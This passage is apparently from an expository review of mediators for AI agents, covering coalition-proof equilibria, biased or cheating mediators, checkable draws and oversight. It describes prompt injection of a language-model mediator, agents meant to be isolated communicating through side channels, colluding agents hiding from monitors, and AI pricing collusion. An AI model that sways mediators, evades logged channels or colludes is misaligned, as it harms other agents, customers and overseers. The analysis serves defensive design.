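The result changes if agents can confer only after hearing their recommendations, as *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria* (Einy and Peleg, 1992) assumes. An agent that has heard "push on" expects 7, the most it can get, so it will not join any new plan, and Aumann's distribution survives. *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations* (Bloch and Dutta, 2006) adds that members of a coalition must be able to believe each other. In Chicken, an agent that hears "yield" would like the other to think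 it heard "push on". So pooling recommendations is most dangerous when the members want the same thing, like agents 1 and 2 in the matching game, or when they can prove what the mediator told them, which software agents might be able to do by forwarding a signed message.

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In an example that Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, any two of three agents can secure a payoff of 3 for one of them and 2 for the other, leaving the third with 0. The payoffs never total more than 5, so the agent with the lowest payoff gets at most 5/3. Whatever the mediator recommends, that agent can find a partner willing to deviate with it, with the partner getting 3 and the agent getting 2.

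A designer can then look for the rule that leaves coalitions the least to gain. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if both agents are told to defect, they gain an average of 1 each by cooperating instead. If both are told to cooperate, either one gains 1 by defecting alone. If the mediator tosses a coin between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, no coalition can expect to gain more than 1/2 per member. But each agent can still expect to gain 1/2 by always defecting, so there is little reason to expect the agents to obey. Finding such a rule is NP-hard in general, although the paper gives an efficient method for games whose network of interactions is close to a tree. The delegation mediator works better in this game,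 since no coalition gains by leaving it.

Coalitions are a bigger threat when agents replace the mediator with direct talk, because the members then also hold pieces of the computation. *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (Heller, 2010) constructs a protocol that resists coalitions of fewer than half the players and shows that, in general, no protocol can resist coalitions of half the players. A trusted mediator has no such limit if its plan is safe against coalitions. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) avoids this limit by using a weaker standard, which counts a coalition's deviation only if it leads to another Nash equilibrium. Under that standard, a protocol that is safe against one agent can be extended to withstand coalitions of any size.

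### A mediator with its own interests

So far the mediator has had no stake in the outcome. An online marketplace that mediates between sellers' agents has a stake because it earns fees, and it may know things about demand that the sellers don't. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, study a principal, an interested party that chooses the mediator's rule *after* learning its own private information. The agents see the rule, report confidentially, receive private messages and then act.

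They find that a communication equilibrium survives if and only if it passes a test based on the same game without communication. For at least one belief the agents could hold about what the principal knows, that game must have an equilibrium that gives no type of principal more than the communication equilibrium does. This is necessary because the principal can always choose a rule that sends no information. It is sufficient because, if the principal proposes an unexpected rule, the agents can adopt that belief, ignore the messages and play that equilibrium.

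Some of the best rules fail this test. In one of Koessler and Skreta's examples, three agents decide whether to adopt a technology. The principal has one of two types. The common type, which has probability 3/4, gets a payoff of 3 if agent 1 adopts. The rare type gets 1 if agent 1 does not adopt. For either type, the gain turns into a large loss if agent 2 adopts and agent 3 doesn't, and the threat of this loss keeps the principal from misreporting its type. The best communication equilibrium gives a payoff of 1 to the common type and 0 to the rare type, for an average of 3/4.

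A principal that already knows its type will not stick to this rule. If it stays silent instead, the common type gets 3 rather than 1 when agent 1 adopts, and the rare type gets 1 rather than 0 when agent 1 doesn't. So whatever the agents conclude from the silence, one of the types prefers silence to the rule. In the only outcome that remains, the common type gets 0 and the rare type gets 1, so the average falls to 1/4. The principal could have kept the average at 3/4 by committing to the rule before it learned its type.

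Early commitment doesn't always help the agents, though. In another example with two equally likely states, a single agent gets 3 for an action that matches the state, 0 for the opposite action and 2 for a safe one. The principal gets 1 if the agent plays safe and 0 otherwise. If the principal chooses the rule before learning the state, it reveals nothing, so the agent plays safe and gets 2. If it chooses afterwards, full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because the agent may take silence as a sign of one particular state and act on it. The agent gets 3 in that equilibrium. A regulator should therefore ask both whether the rule is fixed and whose interests it serves.

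In the model of conflict by Hörner and colleagues, every communication equilibrium survives even if one disputant chooses the rule, because an equilibrium without communication already gives that disputant its worst outcome. Koessler and Skreta assume that the agents can't talk outside the principal's channel, which is realistic for some platforms but not for agents that can reach each other over the internet.

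In direct talk, no single party picks the rule for coordinating the agents. Each speaker may be biased, but a listener usually knows whose interests the speaker serves and can discount the message. A mediator's bias is harder to spot and can affect every recommendation.

### Published rules and checkable draws

Publishing the rule lets agents check for themselves that honesty and obedience pay, but it does not ensure that the mediator follows the rule.

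Suppose the mediator in Chicken announces the best rule, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but secretly favours the first agent. Whenever the rule calls for the second agent to push on and the first to yield, the mediator swaps their recommendations. If both obey, the first agent's average payoff rises from 5.25 to 6.5 and the second's falls to 4. The second agent now always hears "yield", which it would hear three-quarters of the time under the announced rule. It would take about 16 rounds for the chance of an unbroken run of "yield" under that rule to fall to 1%. A milder bias would take much longer to detect, and in a game played once, the second agent can't detect the bias from its single recommendation.

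The agents can prevent this kind of cheating by helping to make the draw. In Chicken, with the list of four equally likely pairs used earlier, it could work like this:

1. The mediator and each agent pick a whole number at random and publish it in encrypted form, so that they can't change it later.
2. The agents reveal their numbers to the mediator, which adds its own and keeps the remainder after division by 4.
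3. The remainder picks one of the four pairs, and the mediator sends each agent its own part.
4. After the agents have acted, everyone reveals their numbers and repeats the calculation.

All four pairs are equally likely if at least one participant chose at random, even if the mediator is working with the other agent. The mediator's number stays secret until the end, so neither agent can work out what the other heard.

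The last step is less suitable when the agents have also reported private information, because checking the calculation would expose their reports. The mediator would then have to run in sealed hardware or prove that it followed the rule without revealing its inputs, as the players do in the encryption protocol described earlier. A checkable draw also doesn't stop the mediator from leaking one agent's recommendation to another before they act. Agents that talk directly can toss a fair coin without these tools, but they all see the result.

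### A language model as mediator

When the mediator is a language model, its weights and prompt determine its rule, which is the probability of each recommendation after every possible report. But nobody can read off those probabilities to check whether the rule meets the truthfulness and obedience conditions. Attestation can show which model is running with which prompt, but not what it will recommend.

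Testing has limits because measuring one probability to within a percentage point takes about 9,600 runs. If two agents have ten types each, testing all 100 combinations takes nearly a million runs, and when agents report in free text, there is no short list of types to test. Two descriptions of the same facts may also lead to different recommendations, so an agent can gain by choosing its words without stating anything false.

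The greater danger is text that manipulates the model instead of informing it. A report may be unusually persuasive, or a document that the mediator reads may contain planted instructions. Joint differential privacy can be used to measure the damage. Suppose that adding a passage to one agent's report raises the probability that another agent is told "yield" from 50% to 90%. Then $\varepsilon+\delta$ must be at least 0.4, so the bound on the gain from lying is at least 40% of the largest payoff, which is too weak to guarantee much.

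Duddu and He measured how often a neutral model leaks information. Their rates should not be used to estimate how far a participant can sway the model's recommendations, which is a related weakness. Researchers could test this by giving a mediator the same case many times, with and without a persuasive passage from one agent, and comparing its recommendations to the other agents.

A model can also favour one side without anyone trying to sway it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* warns that language models pick up human biases from their training text and so would not be neutral, and that a Western perspective could lead to worse outcomes in disputes between cultures. Unlike the cheating by the mediator in Chicken, this bias is unintended, and a checkable draw would not reveal it because it is part of the mediator's rule.

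A safer design gives the model less to decide. The model reads each agent's report separately, so one agent's text can't alter how it reads another's. It translates each report into one of a fixed list of types, and an ordinary program applies the published rule. Planted text can then change only the type the model assigns to its sender. The truthfulness conditions already cover that case, since the agent could have reported the false type anyway. The drawback is that the translation loses anything that doesn't fit the list. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* offers some support for fixed formats. Structured protocols raised the success rate of negotiations to 100%, and checking messages as they were sent made results less variable with both models.

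Language models that talk directly can be persuaded in the same way, and they decide from the text with no program in between. But a message that sways one listener changes only that listener's action, and the others can still respond to what they heard themselves. If a message sways a mediator, it can change what every agent hears, and no agent can notice because the recommendations are private.

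## What a central mediator does for oversight and reliability

A mediator that can change what every agent hears also makes the agents easier to watch. An overseer, such as a regulator or a group of owners, can study one mediator instead of the conversations between every pair of agents. The mediator can keep a single record of messages, work towards a stated objective that others can inspect, and delay a transaction that looks harmful. Overseers can also hold its operator responsible for the result.

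Inspecting agents one at a time is not enough, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls for shared systems outside the agents, much as road safety depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driving lessons. A mediator could be one of these systems, but its advantages depend on conditions that may not hold, and agents that talk directly can have some of the same advantages.

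### One record of messages

A record helps an overseer only if the messages that matter pass through the mediator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. An overseer therefore can't assume that there are no side channels. Chan and colleagues discuss separate channels that online services could open for agents, partly to make their activity easier to monitor. Monitoring such a channel misses whatever agents do elsewhere, so Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to it with faster access and fewer limits. A mediator that raises its clients' payoffs also attracts agents, but they can still talk elsewhere.

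Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause. For example, two agents built on the same model may respond to the same news in the same way.

It therefore helps to record the agents' actions alongside the recommendations. In the earlier game, agents 1 and 2 compare their recommendations, work out what agent 3 was told, and copy it. The mediator's messages look normal, but an overseer who can see the actions can tell that all three agents make the same choice every round. If everyone obeyed, this would happen only one time in four, so the probability of seeing it in four rounds out of four would be 1/256. Colluders could hide for longer by deviating only occasionally, but they would also gain less.

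None of this requires a mediator, since agents can talk directly over a logged channel. The exception is the cryptographic methods that remove the need to trust a mediator, because they also hide much of what an overseer could learn from the messages. A complete record of the two-agent encryption protocol would not show what either agent was told to do. When a larger group splits its secrets into pieces, the overseer would have to record many private channels and reassemble the pieces.

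### An objective to inspect

When agents only talk, there may be no written statement of what the group is trying to achieve. A mediator that chooses its recommendations with a linear program has a formula for welfare and a list of obedience conditions. An inspector can read both, run the program again and check that it gives the announced probabilities.

This tells the inspector what will happen only if the mediator honestly follows its announced rule, the payoffs in the program are right, and the agents play the equilibrium the designer intended. With a trained mediator, the inspector can read the training objective, but the network may have learned something slightly different. The mediator trained for the game with the doubling pot, for instance, ended up very close to the right rule, but an inspector could tell only because someone had worked out that rule by hand.

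Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that show an agent's counterparties, for example, how it handles sensitive data or how much autonomy it has. A mediator could carry one too. They cite TRUSTe, now called TrustARC, as an example of how certification can go wrong. The company certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate turned out to be significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, because a certificate that is easy to get is most useful to those who could not earn trust otherwise. Chan and colleagues therefore want certificates to cover only what people can establish about an agent. For a mediator, that might include which program it runs and how it draws its random numbers, but probably not a promise that it will never treat anyone unfairly.

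### A place to stop a transaction

An overseer can stop an action at the mediator only if the mediator acts for the agents, and then only for agents that have delegated to it. If the mediator just recommends actions, the overseer can withhold a recommendation, but the agents can still do as they like.

Chan and colleagues describe a more general tool called an oversight layer. It monitors an agent's actions, flags those that need attention, and lets a person or a trusted program reject them or give the agent more information. Owners can put such a layer around their own agents even if no one else does, and whether the agents use a mediator or talk directly. A mediator adds a view of several agents at once. If twenty agents each order a reasonable quantity of a scarce part, only someone who sees all twenty orders can tell that together they will exhaust the supply.

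However, the power to intervene can undermine the rule that makes a mediator useful. In the conflict model, the mediator has to let some pairs of strong agents fight, but an overseer who wants to prevent harm would be tempted to intervene. If the agents expect this, the mediator loses its advantage over direct talk.

Delegation has the same problem. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an overseer stops the mediator from defecting for an agent that delegates alone, and makes it cooperate instead, with probability $v$. An agent that stays out and defects against a partner that delegates then expects

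$$(1-v)\cdot 1+v\cdot 3=1+2v,$$

compared with 2 for delegating. Mutual delegation therefore remains an equilibrium only if $v$ is at most 1/2. An overseer can limit the damage by announcing in advance what would justify a stop, such as serious harm to outsiders, and by leaving alone the punishments that keep agents honest or cooperative.

### Someone to answer for the result

AI agents are not legal entities, so responsibility for what they do has to fall on people or companies. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity needn't be public. A trusted intermediary, such as a mediator, could hold it and reveal it when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers can do in criminal investigations.

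Identity binding also protects the mediator's rule, because it stops one owner from posing as many agents. Under joint differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, one false report can raise the chance of a particular recommendation to others from 10% to at most 10.5%. An owner with 20 fake agents could raise it to as much as 27%, because the limit on the increase grows from a factor of $e^{0.05}$ to $e^{20\times0.05}$.

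Even if everyone knows who operates a mediator, it may be unclear who is liable. If the mediator only recommends moves, its operator can say that the agents' owners made the decisions, and the owners can say that they followed its advice. The operator's role is clearer if the mediator submits the moves itself, although the owners still chose to delegate to it. Chan and colleagues note that an employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company could each bear some of the responsibility. An oversight layer can help settle such disputes by recording who approved what.

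Hammond and colleagues call the legal rules on agents' contractual obligations and accountability for harm underdeveloped, and consider the problem especially acute for agents with little or no human oversight. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop, concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is also less mature. If a mediator has a named operator, an injured party has someone to sue, but the claim would not necessarily succeed.

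### Mistakes in teams with a shared goal

A centre might also make a group more reliable by catching mistakes. The best measurements come from teams of agents that all work on the same task, with the centre as orchestrator, so the agents have no reason to lie to it. These studies therefore cover honest mistakes but not manipulation.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of language model, benchmark and team structure, all with the same tools and matched budgets for reasoning. In one structure, a single agent worked alone. In the others, several agents worked in one of four ways:

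- **Independently.** A program joined their answers together without checking them.
- **As peers.** Three agents discussed the task with each other over three rounds.
- **Under an orchestrator.** It divided the work among three agents, checked what they produced and combined the results.
- **In a hybrid.** The agents had an orchestrator but could also talk to each other to a limited extent.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents, 7.8-fold with peers who talked directly, 5.1-fold in the hybrid and 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. Comparing only the orchestrator with direct talk, 4.4 against 7.8, still seems to favour the centre clearly.

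But these figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply even smaller ratios of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator and 0.98 for peers. On average, peers failed slightly less often than orchestrated teams. Error growth also had no significant effect on success in the study's statistical model, which controlled for other features of coordination.

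The next table gives average success rates for each benchmark.

| Task | One agent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | 66% | 62% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 33% | 28% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 32% | 28% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 61% | 63% |
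| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 49% | 51% |

Peers did better than the orchestrated team on the first four tasks and worse on the last two. Most of these differences are small. The command-line and software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per model, so chance could explain the gaps there.

The task mattered more than the choice between peers and an orchestrator. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and both kinds of team did far worse than a single agent. In one example, the orchestrated team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

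The orchestrator caught some mistakes that peers missed. Agents left out information the team had already established in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 11.2% with peers. They contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases with an orchestrator and 11.5% with peers. Numerical errors were equally common in both. Teams with an orchestrator took slightly more turns per task, averaging 27.7, compared with 26.1 for peers and 7.2 for an agent working alone.

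The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Teams helped little or not at all on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time, so stronger models may gain less from either arrangement.

### When the centre makes the mistake

An orchestrator that checks other agents' work can also spread its own errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Adding a reviewer did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

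In the two frameworks with a central agent, or hub, the error spread to all the workers as soon as the hub adopted it. The error also spread through direct talk, reaching every agent within three steps in the two frameworks where all agents read a shared conversation.

For the two frameworks with a hub, Xie and colleagues also planted the error in a worker instead. The infection rate was then only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other, compared with 100% when they planted it in the hub. (A dishonest hub in the Stag Hunt likewise did more damage to cooperation than a dishonest outer agent.)

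This largely explains why errors grew least with an orchestrator in one study but saturated hub networks in the other. In Kim and colleagues' teams, the workers did much of the work, and the orchestrator could correct their mistakes before combining the results. Xie and colleagues planted errors in the hub itself, whose messages the workers treat as instructions. The studies also measure different things, since one estimates extra computation and the other counts how many agents accept a single false claim.

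The shape of the network alone cannot explain why workers' errors stayed contained. In Xie and colleagues' model, $s_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the error, and $\beta$ is the probability that one agent's message passes it on. If agents never correct themselves, the probability after the next round is

$$s_i+(1-s_i)\Big[1-\prod_{j}(1-\beta s_j)\Big],$$

where $j$ runs over the agents whose messages $i$ reads. For a hub with four workers, they estimated $\beta$ at 0.67, using a meaningless codeword instead of a false claim. If the error starts with one worker, the formula implies that it should reach 65% of the team after two rounds and 86% after three. The much lower rates in the experiment suggest that the hub treated workers' claims more critically than the workers treated the hub's.

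Some of this apparent filtering may have another cause. The teams had four agents, so if the rates are average shares of the team, one worker adopting the planted error would make the rate 25%. A rate of 10% or 16% would then mean that often no agent adopted it, perhaps because the hub never gave the affected worker a turn.

Taken at face value, the figures still favour a hub on average. If each of the four agents is equally likely to be the source of an error, the error reaches an average of about 32% or 37% of the team with a hub, depending on the framework, compared with the whole team in a shared conversation. But a designer who uses a hub should put most of the effort into checking it. Building the hub on a different model from the workers may also help, because Reid and colleagues warn that agents based on similar models tend to share weaknesses.

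A simple mediator that draws recommendations from a published list would not pick up a false claim this way. Its equivalent weakness is that a wrong payoff in the linear program can distort the recommendations to every agent.

Errors caught early take less work to correct. In one framework, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work on average, and a correction at the sixth step after 3.9. Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each claim in a message before passing it on and returns claims that contradict established facts. Averaged over their tests, the strictest version kept planted errors out of the final result in 94% of runs. When the filter could check claims but not block or return them, the figure was 3%, about the same as with no filter. An overseer who can only read the log may therefore notice an error but be unable to keep it out of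 the final result.

The strict version of the filter used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, while a faster version used 21,000 and kept errors out in 89% of runs. The filter works on any message route, including direct talk between peers, so agents can gain this kind of reliability without a mediator that decides anything for them.

### Whose welfare the mediator serves

A mediator can be honest, reliable and good for its clients, and still do harm to everyone else. Suppose the two agents in Chicken are firms, and yielding means holding back output. When both yield, their customers lose $c$. Let $q$ be the probability that the mediator tells both to yield, and suppose that it otherwise tells just one of them to. Total welfare, customers included, is

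$$12q+9(1-q)-cq=9+(3-c)q.$$

A mediator that counts only its clients' payoffs chooses $q=1/2$, the highest value at which the clients will obey. If $c$ is 4, the firms get 10.5, the customers lose 2 on average, and the total is 8.5. A mediator that also counted the customers' payoffs would choose $q=0$, for a total of 9. Both mediators face the same obedience conditions, because the customers make no moves in the game. Only the mediator's objective differs, which is a good reason to let outsiders inspect that objective.

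A stronger mediator can do more harm. If the firms delegate their decisions, the mediator can make both yield every time. The firms then get 12 between them, the customers lose 4, and the total falls to 8. A delegation mediator that gets two agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma could also keep two sellers from competing on price.

Hammond and colleagues use *collusion* to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, usually at others' expense. Their main real-world example is algorithms that set fuel prices, which German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017. Studies found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two sellers. Such algorithms can learn that colluding is profitable even if their developers never intended it, so rival sellers don't need a mediator to keep prices high. But a single pricing service that advised all the sellers,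 or set their prices, could do so more directly.

Such a service might at least be easier to investigate, because it has an operator, an objective and a record of what it told each seller. Separate algorithms that have learned to keep prices high may leave no trace of an agreement. Even so, Hammond and colleagues note that existing legislation may not cover AI collusion. The usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion depends on whether the parties communicate, and it may not work for agents that communicate very differently from people.

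### Power and privacy

A mediator can also exploit its own clients. In Chicken, an agent gets 6 if both agents delegate and at most 2 if it alone stays out. The mediator can therefore charge each agent a fee of up to 4 without giving either a reason to leave. At the highest fee, each agent keeps 2 and the mediator collects 8.

At any fee above 4/3, the agents would do better in the equilibrium where both randomise, which gives them 14/3 each, but they would have to leave the mediator together to reach it. A rival mediator or a right to leave as a group would limit the fee. A regulator should also look at how the mediator treats agents that stay out, because that treatment determines how much it can charge the others, a power that no one has under direct talk.

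Privacy is harder to reconcile with oversight, because a record that helps an overseer can also stop agents from being honest. In the conflict model, the mediator's advantage depends on confidentiality. Publishing the record after the agents have acted does no harm if they never meet anyone again, but an agent that expects future opponents to read it has a new reason to hide its weakness.

Linking agents to real people adds to the risk. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked identity records could threaten people's safety and deter whistleblowers, and that attackers could use agents' identifiers to target particular agents and their users. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use. A mediator that holds both its clients' identities and their private reports would be an especially attractive target.

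A mediator that only makes recommendations largely avoids this problem. A mediator that also needs reports could publish its rule, give the overseer its random draws and recommendations, and keep the reports sealed unless someone makes a specific complaint.
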